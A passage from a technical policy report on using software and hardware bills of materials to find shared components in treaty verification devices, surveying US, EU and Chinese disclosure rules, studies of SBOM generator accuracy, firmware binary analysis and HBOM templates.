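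Commerce has other ways to test a declaration. It can require reports under oath and subpoena documents and witnesses, and companies must keep their main business records for at least ten years. A supplier that won't show its trade secrets to the car company can send the evidence directly to Commerce. A similar arrangement could help with device makers, because a chip designer might give a treaty laboratory an inventory that it wouldn't give a customer.

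Companies may hire an outside assessor to investigate their suppliers, but the assessor can't be under Chinese or Russian control. Commerce also considers whether the assessor has a financial incentive to please the company. In a treaty, each side would probably object to assessors tied to the other, so the parties would need joint teams, assessors from third countries, or two separate assessments.

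A software update alone does not require a new declaration, although a company must correct its declaration within 60 days of discovering an error that could mislead Commerce about a component's true source. This is reasonable for cars, which may receive many updates from the same approved supplier, but under the same rule a verification device could gain a new shared library in such an update without anyone having to report it.

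#### How well companies know their suppliers

Before writing the rule, Commerce consulted car manufacturers and their suppliers. It concluded that manufacturers usually know their immediate suppliers well but know much less about the firms behind them. Shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic had forced many manufacturers to examine their hardware suppliers, but detailed knowledge of software supply chains was still "largely unachieved". This assessment predates the rule and came from consultations, not a survey that measured adoption. Still, it suggests that a treaty body could not assume that a device maker already has a complete record of its supply chain.

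Knowing the supplier's name may not be enough either. The Federal Register reports that public data often does not show whether a firm has ties to China or Russia. A treaty would therefore need a record of who controls each producer, as well as the producer's name. A tap and a meter might contain chips from two brands with the same owner, and a government could pressure both brands through that owner.

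The first year of enforcement has been hard for outsiders to follow. Ford needed permission for its Lincoln Nautilus because it develops the car's software in the United States but installs it in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Before the rule was final, a suppliers' association asked whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code".

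Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control need an authorisation to sell cars with the covered systems, wherever the parts come from. A component list free of Chinese and Russian parts would therefore not have been enough for Volvo Cars or Polestar, which are both majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely. Volvo said in May 2026 that it had received an authorisation. Popa (2026) reported in June, in *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*, that Commerce had then refused one to Polestar, even though the company builds its Polestar 3 in South Carolina.

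The Commerce Department does not publish its decisions on individual applications, so it's hard to tell why the two companies got different answers. It can keep these decisions private because it answers to only one government. A treaty body that approved one state's device and rejected another's without giving reasons would quickly lose the second state's trust.

US policy may become stricter still. In December 2026, lawmakers from both parties agreed on a bill to ban vehicles and connected technology linked to China and other adversaries (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*). The first prohibitions would start in January 2027. If the United States and China both applied this approach to verification devices, each would reject devices containing the other's chips. The parties would have to buy from third countries or examine the disputed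 parts together.

Excluding a rival's components could create new shared dependencies. AsiaOne reports that General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027. If every maker of taps and meters did the same, they might all turn to the few remaining suppliers of a network chip. The devices would then be safer from Chinese sabotage but more exposed to a flaw in that one chip. If the inventory were collected only to check where parts came from, the devices would pass despite this new risk.

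### Medical devices and the EU

Under section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, a company that wants to market an internet-capable medical device must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM covering the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The agency gets the SBOM before the device goes on sale, when the company has most reason to cooperate. A treaty could similarly prohibit installing a verification device until its supplier has provided an inventory. Section 524B does not require an HBOM, so a treaty would have to add a requirement to list the device's chips.

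The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover far more products when it fully applies on 11 December 2027. It applies to most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. As CISA notes, manufacturers must include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and list at least the top-level dependencies. The 2021 US guidance set the same minimum, so suppliers could still leave out shared libraries further down.

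Manufacturers do not have to publish the SBOM or give it to customers. National market surveillance authorities can ask for it when they need it to check that a product follows EU rules. An inspector from outside the EU has no such right, and a treaty body that buys the device has one only if its contract includes it.

One provision of the act resembles the search a treaty body would make. A group of national authorities can order a study of how far the EU depends on particular software components, especially open-source ones. The authorities may then ask every manufacturer in a product category for its SBOM and pass combined results to the group without identifying the manufacturers. These results could show that a large share of network equipment relies on one library, but not whether the tap and the meter in a particular data centre both use it, which a treaty body would need to know.

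Verification devices could also fall outside the act, because it exempts products made or modified exclusively for national security or defence and those designed specifically to process classified information. An ordinary network tap sold to European companies would need an SBOM, but a version built only for treaty inspectors might not. This is a small reason to start from commercial equipment, but the popular shared parts that such equipment tends to contain are a larger reason not to.

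### China's rules on flaws

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. If a tap contained a Chinese network chip, the Chinese government could learn of a flaw in the chip before the foreign Verifier did. If the power meter contained the same chip, the government would have early warning of a flaw in two layers at once.

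The same rules forbid people to share unpublished vulnerabilities with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that found a flaw in a jointly approved device might therefore need an exemption to tell foreign inspectors. If the parties to a treaty compare inventories to find shared components, the treaty should also specify who is told about a flaw in one of them, and how soon.

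China has a national standard for software supply chain security, GB/T 43698-2024, but the "T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory. A treaty would probably have to include its own inventory requirement for Chinese suppliers.

### What a foreign inspector could use

Existing disclosure duties work because a government can punish a company that lies to it. In the hardest case for AI verification, the government is suspected of violating the treaty and its companies are helping it, so these duties give a Verifier much less assurance. A US firm that gave false information to Commerce would risk prosecution. If the same firm gave a false inventory to Chinese inspectors at Washington's request, US prosecutors would have little reason to pursue it. The same problem would arise with a Chinese firm and American inspectors.

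Existing disclosure requirements are more useful for suppliers outside the Prover's control. The Verifier's government can compel its own device makers to keep records. A chip designer in a third country may already have an inventory because its customers sell in the EU, and could agree to share it under a contract. In both cases the treaty body would be asking for access to an existing document, which is easier than asking a company to trace its suppliers for the first time.

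Older disclosures could also reveal that later ones are false. Suppose a company prepares an SBOM for EU regulators in 2028, and a treaty body requests one for the same product in 2030. If the second SBOM omits a library that was in the first, the company must explain the change. It would have had no treaty-related reason to hide the library in 2028 unless it already expected the product to be used in a verification device. The inspector would need the company's permission or a European authority's help to see the first SBOM, and the comparison would work only for a product that had already been sold commercially.

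For everything else, the treaty would have to create its own disclosure duty. That duty could combine the medical-device requirement to submit the SBOM before approval, the car rule's treatment of deliberate ignorance, and M-26-05's focus on the software actually running. It would also have to cover the open-source code and firmware that the car rule exempts and the deeper dependencies that EU law lets manufacturers omit. The Verifier could refuse to accept data from a device without an adequate inventory, which may be the only penalty that doesn't depend on the Prover's courts.

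## Producing a software inventory and measuring what it misses

A treaty can oblige a maker to hand over a software inventory, which someone usually compiles by running a program called an SBOM generator. Two generators can produce very different lists for the same software. The most important measure in a search for shared components is *recall*, the share of the software's components that the inventory lists. An inspector can check a false entry with some extra time, but a library missing from the inventory cannot be matched to anything in another device's inventory.

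### Source code, build and binary

A generator can examine software at three points. The first is before the build, when it reads the files in which programmers declare the libraries they want. This can be done while designers can still replace a library, and it can reveal the packages needed for testing and building as well as those that will run on the device. But the declarations may allow a range of versions, and the build can skip an optional library or pull in a file that nobody declared.

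A generator can record the files that the compiler reads while building the firmware. Exact versions, compiler settings and copied source files are all visible together only at this stage. The record misses anything that enters the device later, such as a key that the device creates when it first starts. It also normally comes from the maker's own computers, so a dishonest maker could alter it.

After the build, an analyst can search the *binary*, the program in the form that the processor runs, for traces of known components. The analyst needs only the device, and can find files that somebody added late. But compiling discards most of the names and structure in the source code, so the resulting list probably has the lowest recall of the three for embedded software.

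Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias (2026) note in *Software Dark Matter* that most SBOMs are made after the build, but that the tools mainly read the records that package managers leave behind. A tool that inventories the finished tap could therefore just repeat those records without examining the binary.

A Verifier that distrusts the maker needs a list made from the binary, because that is the only list it can produce without the maker's help. This list will have too many gaps to be enough by itself. A build record would fill many of them if both parties watch the build on a computer they have both inspected. Proving that the firmware on the device came from that build is a separate task. A list that the maker produces alone is still useful because the Verifier can test its claims.

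### Programs with a lockfile

According to CISA's 2026 guidance, recipients can now expect accurate data in an SBOM. The best evidence for this comes from programs that get their libraries through a *package manager*, a tool that downloads the libraries a program declares and any libraries those depend on in turn. Many package managers save a *lockfile*, which records the exact version of every dependency they installed. The *manifest*, in which programmers declare the libraries they want, usually lists only direct dependencies and may allow a range of versions, such as 1.2.1 to 1.5.3.

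Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran two popular open-source generators, Syft and Trivy, on 1,936 lockfiles from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The two tools produced identical lists and missed none of more than 270,000 dependencies. The lockfiles were both the input and the standard for checking the output, so the test showed that the tools copy lockfiles accurately, but not that the lockfiles match the finished programs. The test also covered only names and versions. A Rust package can contain a C library, for example, but the lockfile lists only the package.

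A lockfile can also be hard to generate after the build. Zhou and colleagues could automatically generate one for 96.4% of the Rust projects that lacked it, but for only 19.1% of such Python projects, which use many incompatible build tools. A lockfile generated later may also list newer versions than the maker used. A treaty should therefore require the lockfile from the original build.

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found much larger differences between tools, even with lockfiles. They took 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub, generated a new lockfile for each, and measured the share of its packages that each tool listed. Besides Syft and Trivy, they tested cdxgen, a generator from the CycloneDX project. The percentages below are averages across projects.

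| Tool | JavaScript, with lockfiles | Rust, with lockfiles | Without a lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% | Empty list |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% | Empty list |
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% | JavaScript: nearly complete if the packages install; Rust: 3.2% |

Much of the JavaScript gap comes from *development dependencies*, packages that are needed to build or test a program but do not run in the finished product. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the product needs and none of the 4,930 development packages. In two projects that used other package managers, it listed both kinds in full. Trivy leaves out development dependencies by default, but because of a bug it still lists some of the packages that those dependencies rely on, and these look like direct dependencies of the program. The small gap in cdxgen's lists came partly from a rule that skips any folder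 called "examples".

An inventory meant to show what runs on the tap can reasonably leave out a testing tool, but someone who corrupts a package used to build the firmware can change the firmware. Prado and colleagues argue that development and deployment inventories are both useful, and that each entry should state its scope. A treaty body should ask for both. Otherwise it could mistake a list that deliberately omits development packages for one that is badly incomplete, or the reverse.

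Empty lists are more worrying than short ones. Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy return an SBOM with no components, which an inattentive reader could mistake for a program with no dependencies. A dishonest maker could delete the lockfile before running the tool and still truthfully name the tool and its version in the inventory.

None of the three tools filled in the supplier field for any package, so someone would have to research the producers by hand if the parties want to know who controls each component. Syft and Trivy also recorded no hashes, while cdxgen recorded them for about 98% of packages.

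The tools can also describe the same package differently. One JavaScript project used a modified copy of a package from GitHub. Trivy gave its version, 0.1.3, while cdxgen gave a revision identifier and Syft gave a download address. All three entries point to the right package, but a program comparing them would probably count three different packages. Prado and colleagues conclude that better software alone can't remove many of these differences, because the SBOM standards specify how to record a dependency but not precisely which dependencies to include. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on a rule for which ones to include.

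Results for the same tools also differ between the two studies. Trivy found every Rust dependency in the first study and 83.85% in the second. Zhou and colleagues got empty lists from both Syft and Trivy for the standard lockfile of npm, the main JavaScript package manager, whereas Prado and colleagues got thousands of entries from Syft for a single npm project. The second team used slightly newer releases and different projects, which may explain the difference. Inspectors should test the exact release they plan to use on software like the device's own rather than rely on a published score.

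### When tools disagree

In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six SBOM generators on 3,287 ordinary projects in C and C++, Java and Python, whether or not the projects had lockfiles. They ran the tools in October 2024 and repeated the experiment with newer versions a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total. In the first round, two tools agreed on average on only 7.84% of packages for C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java.

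These figures sound worse than they are. Wang and colleagues divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list:

agreement = packages that match ÷ packages in the longer list

If one tool lists 100 packages and another lists only 20 of those, the agreement is 20%, even though neither list contains a false entry. Two entries counted as a match only if they had the same name and sufficiently similar versions and Package-URLs. For C and C++, agreement between ort and sbom-tool was 76.21% by name alone but only 2.83% under a slightly stricter rule, mainly because ort rarely supplied a Package-URL. Much of the apparent disagreement about a program's contents can therefore come from differences in how tools label the same packages.

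Accuracy was also poor. The researchers compiled a reference list by hand for 100 small Python projects, which used a total of 660 packages. The best tool, GitHub's gh-sbom, had a recall of 58.50%, but it produced usable lists for only 36 of the projects. The recall of cdxgen was 42.96%, and one tool found none of the packages. No tool got more than 20% of suppliers or licences right. Incomplete project records partly explain these results, since about three-quarters of the packages had no stated version.

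Syft's recall in this test was 12.39%, although Zhou and colleagues had measured 100% for the same tool and programming language. The projects and reference lists differed, but the gap is most likely so large because every project in the Zhou test had a lockfile. CISA's expectation of accurate data is therefore reasonable for component names and versions in a program with a lockfile, but much too optimistic for software in general.

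After a year of updates, agreement between tools showed no statistically significant improvement. In October 2025, it averaged 6.77% for C and C++, 8.42% for Python and 8.70% for Java. On average, a new version of a tool agreed with its predecessor on only about half of the packages (46.96% to 52.61%, depending on the language). If the tap's inventory dates from 2026 and the power meter's from 2027, some of the differences between them may come from an update to the tool that generated them.

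The parties should therefore keep a copy of the generator and agree on when to replace it. Before switching, they could run the old and new versions on the same firmware and explain every change in the list. They should also use one output format, because Wang and colleagues found that the format affects the list's contents. In C and C++ projects, Syft and gh-sbom agreed on 32.41% of packages in SPDX format but only 9.15% in CycloneDX, partly because gh-sbom gets its data from different sources for the two formats.

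Even an accurate SBOM doesn't show whether the listed code runs. Zhou and colleagues fed their accurate SBOMs to two vulnerability scanners and checked the results by hand in 16 projects. They could confirm only 9 of the 113 reported vulnerabilities, mostly because the projects never called the faulty code. An inspector should still keep such components in the inventory, since a later update might start using them.

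### Firmware and C code

The tap's firmware, operating system and cryptographic library are probably written in C. *Drop the Golden Apples* (2025) notes that C and C++ have no central package repository. C programmers often copy a library's source code into their own, so there may be no manifest or lockfile for a generator to read.

Embedded devices are harder to inventory because their makers try to save space. *Automated SBOM-Driven Vulnerability Triage for IoT Firmware* (2026) lists several common techniques. Makers pack the files into compressed file systems that an analyst needs special tools to open. They often use BusyBox, a single program that replaces many small Unix tools, and they strip function names out of the finished programs. They also use *static linking*, which copies a library's code into the program that needs it.

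In *dynamic linking*, the library remains a separate file, and the program lists the libraries it must load. An analyst can read that list even in a stripped program. Static linking removes both the separate file and the list entry. If the tap and the power meter both contain the same statically linked arithmetic library, an inspector could read every file name on both devices without finding it.

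Copied code is even harder to identify, because only part of the original may be present. *BinaryAI* (2024) describes a tool that matches functions in a binary with the source code of known projects. In a test on 150 binaries with 1,045 known components, the tool missed 366 components, 312 of which had been only partly reused. A few hundred lines of signature code copied into the tap's logging program would also be a partly reused component.

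Programmers may also rename the code they copy. Java developers do this routinely to stop two versions of a library from clashing, and C programmers can do the same by adding a prefix to every function name. Renaming is usually innocent, but it defeats any tool that searches for the original names, and a maker could do it just as easily to hide a library.

The maker of the tap buys a network chip, and the chip vendor supplies its firmware as a binary. A build record will show that the maker included this file but not what the vendor put inside. In *RelicBOM*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a file in the software of a car's entertainment system. Its name suggested graphics, but its text identified a release of QNX Neutrino, a commercial operating system. Neither of the two firmware scanners they tried on it reported QNX.

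There is little reason for ordinary generators to list the compiler and other build tools, but a treaty inventory needs them. Compilers often leave a line of text in the binary, such as "GCC: (GNU) 9.3.0". The tool built by Yu and colleagues ignores these lines when it looks for components, but a treaty laboratory should keep them because they could show that the same compiler built the software in the tap and the meter. The lines are weak evidence, since a maker can delete or change them and a corrupted compiler would probably leave the same line as a clean one. The build record should therefore include a hash of the compiler. It should also list the compiler's support libraries, because compilers add small routines of their own to many programs.

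### Files that no package accounts for

One way to find omissions is to check the files on a system against the records. Reddypalle and colleagues built a tool, DarkFiles, that does this. It lists every file, then removes from the list temporary files such as logs, followed by files that belong to a known package or are in a programming language's usual package locations. The remaining files are *untracked*. A second step traces which untracked files the system's start-up programs can reach, and also looks for passwords and keys.

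They first applied it to container images, which bundle a program with most of the operating system files it needs. They examined the Debian and Ubuntu images among the 5,000 most popular on Docker Hub, a public collection. Every image had some untracked files, which made up 30% of an image's files on average (the median was 21%). Most of the untracked files were probably harmless, and the second step cut the number worth reviewing to about 1% of all files.

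Some of that 1% was serious. A widely used image for Jenkins, a system that automates software builds, contained the secret keys that a server uses to prove its identity, so every installation made from the image had the same keys when each should have had its own. If the analysis computers for the taps and the power sensors both started from such an image, the two layers would share a secret key, and a list of libraries would not show that they did.

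In Java, untracked dependencies were concentrated in a few packages. The 1,000 most popular projects in the main Java repository had none. The researchers then selected 4,889 packages whose names suggested that they contained other people's code. These had about 12 dependencies on average, between five and six of them untracked. This sample isn't representative of Java as a whole, but it shows how many dependencies can go untracked when developers bundle libraries inside a package.

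An inventory can also list the right library but the wrong version. Among about 2,000 plugins for Jenkins, 57 contained a different version of a library from the one their metadata declared. In some cases the declared version was safe and the actual one was vulnerable. A wrong version could mislead an inspector more than a missing entry, because the inspector would see a version listed and have less reason to check it.

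The last test took place at a software company with about 9,000 engineers, which already scanned its software and kept SBOMs from its builds. It still had untracked files, mostly because scripts that set up its computers downloaded programs from elsewhere. Some of these programs came from servers that had since shut down, so nobody could trace their origin. In response, the company packaged the files properly and added similar checks to its set-up process.

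Reddypalle and colleagues did not test embedded firmware, and DarkFiles would miss some of its main problems. It works with whole files, so it would not detect a library copied into a program that a package already accounts for. It also counts every file in certain trusted folders as tracked, even a malicious one. But the basic check suits a verification device well, because a tap should have far fewer files than a general-purpose server and the parties could require an explanation for every one. Sealing the device after inspection would prevent much of the kind of later drift that the researchers found at the company.

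### Identifying code in a binary

Most tools that identify components in a binary compare it with a reference collection of known libraries or product names. They miss many components even when the collection is good. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Liu, Xu and others of eleven such tools on 1,873 libraries, in which average recall was below 60%. The databases of the open-source tools in that test contained every library they were supposed to find. The tools may do worse on real firmware. *Insecure Ingredients?* (2025) points out that researchers in this field typically compile the test binaries themselves, and that performance drops on other collections.

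Yu and colleagues tested what happens when the reference collection doesn't contain the component. They selected 1,173 programs and libraries from Debian, a version of Linux, whose projects were missing from the references of existing tools. Four existing tools correctly identified the project behind at most 0.3% of the files. The choice of files almost guaranteed this result, so it doesn't mean the tools are useless. But they almost never identify a component missing from their references, and a chip vendor's private code is likely to be missing.

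Their own tool, RelicBOM, works from the readable text that survives in a binary, such as error messages and copyright notices. It proceeds in two steps:

1. A language model reads selected pieces of text and proposes components and versions. It does this once with the help of a catalogue of known products and once without.
2. A fixed set of rules checks each proposal against the binary. The rules reject a name that appears nowhere in the file, and they separate code that the file contains from libraries that it only loads or mentions.

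RelicBOM identified the right project for 39.6% of the files. Without the catalogue-free pass, this fell to 9.5%. About 79% of the components it reported were correct. It gave the right version for 44.5% of the projects it identified, and for 89.3% of those where a single piece of text contained both the name and the version. When no text gave the version, it usually left the field blank rather than guessing.

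The 39.6% comes from a test of whether RelicBOM could identify the project each file belonged to. The test did not measure how many of the libraries inside each file the tool found, so the figure is not the recall of a full inventory. Another 198 of the files did not contain their project's name, so the tool had no way to identify them.

The researchers also tried RelicBOM on 101 proprietary firmware images from cars and network security appliances, some of which are probably quite similar to a network tap. It reported 193 products, including 148 that neither of two established scanners reported. Two security researchers checked these 148 and found evidence for all of them in the binaries. But nobody had an accurate list of what the images contained, so the number of components RelicBOM missed is unknown. *UniBOM* (2025) has a similar limitation. It compares tools on 258 firmware images from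 wireless gateways, using the known vulnerabilities each tool leads to, which does not reveal what all the tools missed. Whether inventories of a real device's complete firmware meet CISA's expectation of accurate data remains largely untested.

RelicBOM would be practical for a treaty laboratory. Yu and colleagues estimate that processing an image with 1,000 program files would take a little over two hours and cost less than $5. The language model can also run on the laboratory's own computers, so inspectors wouldn't have to send confidential firmware to an outside company.

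In a treaty, the main weakness of identifying software components from name and version text is that the maker can edit this text. A dishonest maker could delete a library's name and version, or insert the name of a different product. Matching the code itself against a reference collection is harder to fool in this way, but it works only for components in the collection. Inspectors should use both methods, after adding all the maker's declared components to the reference collection.

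### A procedure for a distrusted maker

The makers of the software in these studies were mostly not trying to deceive anyone. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 studies and lists hidden packages and tampering among the barriers to using SBOMs. In one known trick, which exploits differences between generators, an attacker writes a project file that the package manager understands but a particular generator misreads, so a component enters the program without appearing in the inventory. The procedure below is an inference from the studies, and nobody has tried it on a verification device.

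The parties would first pin the build by agreeing on the source code, any lockfiles, and the compiler and its settings, and storing copies of everything with hashes. The build computer should have no internet connection, so that scripts cannot download anything unlisted. During the build, a logging tool would record each file that the compiler and other build tools open. Reddypalle and colleagues also favour making inventories from build records, and mention SBOMit, a project that does this with signed records of each build step.

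Someone would then have to match the files in the log to components. This is easy for a library that arrived as a complete package but slow for a single C file that an engineer copied years ago. If nobody can trace a file's origin, it should stay in the inventory as an unknown component with its hash, because a matching hash in another device's inventory would still reveal a shared dependency.

Next, both parties would run fixed versions of several generators on the same stored files, with one output format. They should keep every component that any tool reports, at least until somebody has checked it. Keeping only the components that most tools report would discard useful results. For example, cdxgen looks for names and versions in file names, so it can find libraries that programmers copied by hand and other tools may miss. The same method also produced nonsense entries such as "for@license",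 but a person can dismiss those in seconds.

Each party's laboratory would separately analyse firmware it had read from a device itself, not a copy supplied by the maker. It would account for every file, compare the code with known libraries and search the remaining text for the names of other components. Before doing this, the laboratories should measure their recall, the share of components they find. One party could build test firmware with 40 components and keep the list secret from the other. If the other party's laboratory finds 26 of them, its recall is 65%, and it should expect to miss roughly a third of the components in similar firmware. The test firmware should use the same compiler, settings and kinds of static linking as the real device, because binaries that are easier to analyse would overstate recall.

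The parties would then compare the results and record every disagreement. The table illustrates this with invented findings for the example tap.

| Component | Build log | Generators | Binary analysis | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Yes | Three of three | Found, same version | Accept the entry |
| Arithmetic library | Yes | One of three | Not found | Keep the entry; compile the library and search the firmware for its functions |
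| Copied signature code | Yes, as one C file | None | Not found | Trace the file and list it as a variant of the original project |
| Testing tool | No | Two of three | Not found | Move it to a separate list of development tools |
| Network chip firmware | Yes, as a ready-made file | None | Text names an operating system | Ask the chip vendor for an inventory |
| Compression library | No | None | Found | Withhold approval until someone explains how it got there |

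The compression library is the most serious finding. It must have entered after the build or inside a ready-made file, unless the analysis mistook text that mentions the library for the library itself. The arithmetic library is a much more ordinary case, since binary analysis often misses components that are present. The parties should not delete it from the inventory just because one method missed it. Each entry should record the method and evidence behind it so that a later inspector can re-examine it.

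Honest makers would also have a long list of disagreements, so such a list is not a sign of cheating. This also gives dishonest makers an excuse. Reddypalle and colleagues observe that SBOM producers can plausibly blame missing components on their tools' limits, and the low recall in these studies makes this excuse believable. A jointly supervised build log weakens it, because the log shows which files went into the firmware even if every generator missed them. The log doesn't help with the chip vendor's ready-made firmware, whose contents never passed through that build.

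## Producing a hardware inventory, from circuit board to chip design

The parties can supervise the build of a tap's firmware, but not the manufacture of the chips that run it. Several factories may have made those chips years earlier, for customers with no connection to the treaty. A hardware inventory therefore depends heavily on what suppliers know and are willing to disclose.

### The HBOM Framework

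The most detailed public template is probably CISA's HBOM Framework, published in September 2023. It comes from a supply chain task force that CISA runs with industry, through a working group with co-chairs from Verizon, HP and NASA. Using it is voluntary, and vendors and purchasers can choose the fields and level of detail that suit their purpose.

The framework divides these purposes into compliance, security and availability. A purchaser might check whether a product contains anything from a region under a forced-labour ban, whether a distrusted company made one of its chips, or whether a lockdown in Shenzhen would interrupt supplies. One availability use is looking for "commonalities/single-points-of-failure" in a supply chain. But the availability fields leave out a component's version, and the security fields leave out its date code. A treaty body needs both the version and the date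 code, since a flaw may affect only one version of a chip or only one production run.

There are 47 fields, 15 of them for locations. The table shows some of the fields that matter most for a treaty, filled in for a fictional network chip.

| Field | Example entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `comp_supplier` | Example Networks | Company that supplied the chip |
| `comp_manufacturer` | Example Foundry, Fab 10 | Company and factory that made the silicon |
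| `comp_mfg_location` | Dresden, Germany | Location of that factory |
| `assy_and_test_supplier` | Example Packaging | Company that packaged and tested the chip |
| `comp_manufacturer_pn` | EN-4100 | Manufacturer's part number |
| `comp_version` | Hardware Version 3.2 | Version of the hardware or firmware |
| `technology_node` | 28 nm | Generation of the manufacturing process |
| `comp_datecode` | 260408 | Date or production lot |

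The supplier field has the same ambiguity that CISA later removed from its software guidance. The framework defines a supplier as a seller other than the original maker, but its semiconductor example uses the field for the chip's brand. A treaty template should have separate fields for the brand and for each distributor.

The location fields are more helpful, because they separate the factory that made the silicon from the site that packaged and tested it. In 2023, CISA found CycloneDX equivalents for only 10 of the 47 fields, and for none of the location fields. The framework covers firmware only briefly and records who provided a component's firmware but not where that provider got it.

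CISA does not seem to have revised the framework since. It has moved the original announcement to its web archive, and Vought's January 2026 memorandum still cited the 2023 edition as an optional reference. The working group considered its text a start, called for practical trials, and left basic questions open, including what right a customer has to an HBOM and how anyone could verify one.

India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, recommends in its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM and HBOM* (2025) that public bodies and essential services require a complete hardware bill of materials (HBOM) in every hardware contract. The minimum fields include serial numbers, test results and an entry for each component's sub-components. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the law firm AZB & Partners notes in *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025).

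Neither template has a field for the circuit designs a chip vendor licensed from others, or for the software it used to design the chip. CERT-In's field for intellectual property licences comes closest, but its description mainly covers firmware and embedded software.

### From the board to the design software

A purchaser can see less at each step from the circuit board down to the chip design. The table describes ordinary commercial practice in general terms, because no survey seems to have measured how often purchasers receive each kind of information.

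| Level | What it is | Who knows the details | Does a purchaser normally learn them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Circuit board with its parts | Device maker and assembly factory | Not as a list, but the parts are visible |
| Packaged chip | Chip in its protective case | Device maker and chip vendor | Yes, usually from the markings |
| Die | Piece of silicon inside the case | Chip vendor | Seldom |
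| Design block | Reusable circuit design within the chip | Chip designer and the block's licensor | The main processor often, smaller blocks seldom |
| Foundry | Factory that makes silicon to other firms' designs | Chip vendor and foundry | Sometimes the company or country |
| Design software | Programs that turn a design into a layout | Chip designer | Almost never |

Two devices with different brand names can contain the same circuit board. Small manufacturers often buy a ready-made computer module with a processor and memory and build their product around it. If the makers of the tap and the power meter both used the same module, an inventory of finished products would not show the connection, but a parts list for each device would.

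A chip's part number identifies a product, which may share its silicon die with other products. Vendors often sell one die under several part numbers, for example with some features switched off in the cheaper versions. A company can also buy dies from another firm and sell them under its own brand. Two parts lists with no number in common may therefore describe devices with identical silicon. The vendor knows which die a chip contains, but a purchaser would have to ask or have a laboratory open the package, which usually destroys the chip.

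Some packages hold several dies, called *chiplets*, which may come from different companies. *ChipletQuake* (2025) notes that a firm can't practically help develop every chiplet it buys, so it must rely on the manufacturers unless it has strong security measures of its own. Processors from two rival brands could contain the same bought-in chiplet, so a treaty's HBOM should list every die in a package, just as it lists every part of an assembly.

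Different dies can still contain the same *design block*, a reusable circuit design, often licensed from another firm, that a chip designer builds into a larger chip. Vendors usually advertise the main processor design, such as an Arm core, because programmers need to know which instructions it accepts. They say much less about smaller blocks, such as the circuit that generates random numbers. If that circuit's output is predictable, an attacker may be able to work out the signing keys of every device that relied on it. The tap and the meter could both be vulnerable even though their chips come from different brands and factories.

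The drivers a device loads sometimes reveal which of these blocks it contains. Linux, for example, has one driver, stmmac, for an Ethernet circuit that Synopsys has licensed to several chip makers. If the tap and the meter both load this driver, their network hardware probably contains the same design. This method does not work for circuits that need no driver.

Research on tracing design blocks is at an early stage. According to *BlindMarket* (2026), existing methods mostly start after a factory has made the chip and cover the design stages poorly. The paper proposes tracking blocks on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. It also offers a way for a buyer and a seller to check a block's logic mathematically without trusting a third party or exposing confidential designs. This would suit rival states, but a ledger covers only the blocks that their owners enter in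 it and would not help with chips already on the market.

Two unrelated chip designs can end up with the same weakness if the same foundry makes both. Someone there might tamper with both, or both might include circuits the foundry supplies to its customers, such as ready-made memory. The HBOM Framework recommends recording the foundry separately from the chip's brand, so a purchaser who uses the framework would at least ask which foundry made the chip.

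Chip design software poses the same risk as a compiler: a corrupted version could add the same weakness to every chip designed with it. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of this software, so two chips are quite likely to have been designed with some of the same tools, even if their brands differ.

### Why a chip is harder to identify than a file

Part numbers are a poor substitute for the identifiers that software has. CISA gives several examples:

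- Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 processor also has the part number SM8350.
- The description "Samsung DDR4 64GB Memory" covers 21 part numbers.
- After Cisco bought the company Cerent, the part that Cerent called 87-21-00002 became Cisco 800-06742-01.

Company names vary in the same way, and CISA warns that such differences can also make it hard to link a product's HBOM to its SBOM. A treaty body would need to keep a list of equivalent names and update it as companies merge. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal to add suppliers' financial status and corporate relationships to HBOMs, which would help with this.

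One part number can also cover several versions of a chip. When a vendor finds an error in a chip, it may fix the design and keep selling the chip under the same number, with only a revision letter or date code to show the change. Two taps with identical parts lists could then have different flaws. The inventory should record the revision and date code for each physical device, along with the revision number that can be read electronically from many chips.

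Chips may pass through several companies before they reach a device maker, and the paperwork may list only the last one. The defence contractor BAE Systems makes its suppliers document the whole route. Its *Piece Parts and Sub-Contracted Assemblies Traceability Barcoding User's Guide* allows up to five tiers of part numbers for one item, and the lowest tier must always be the original manufacturer. A treaty body could demand the same records from its device makers. These records would show which distributors two devices have in common, but they stop at the chip's manufacturer and don't cover design blocks.

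#### Counterfeits

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains that counterfeits include recycled chips and chips with altered markings. An HBOM copied from altered markings would list the wrong chip.

Nobody knows how common counterfeit parts are, but ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect electronic parts, publishes annual counts. In ERAI's *2024 Annual Report*, Akhoundov counts 1,055 suspect counterfeit or nonconforming parts, the most since 2015. Akhoundov calls this a 25% increase, although ERAI's figure of 786 for 2023 would make it 34%. Counterfeiters targeted many parts that purchasers could easily have bought from authorised distributors, so choosing common chips is not enough to protect against counterfeits.

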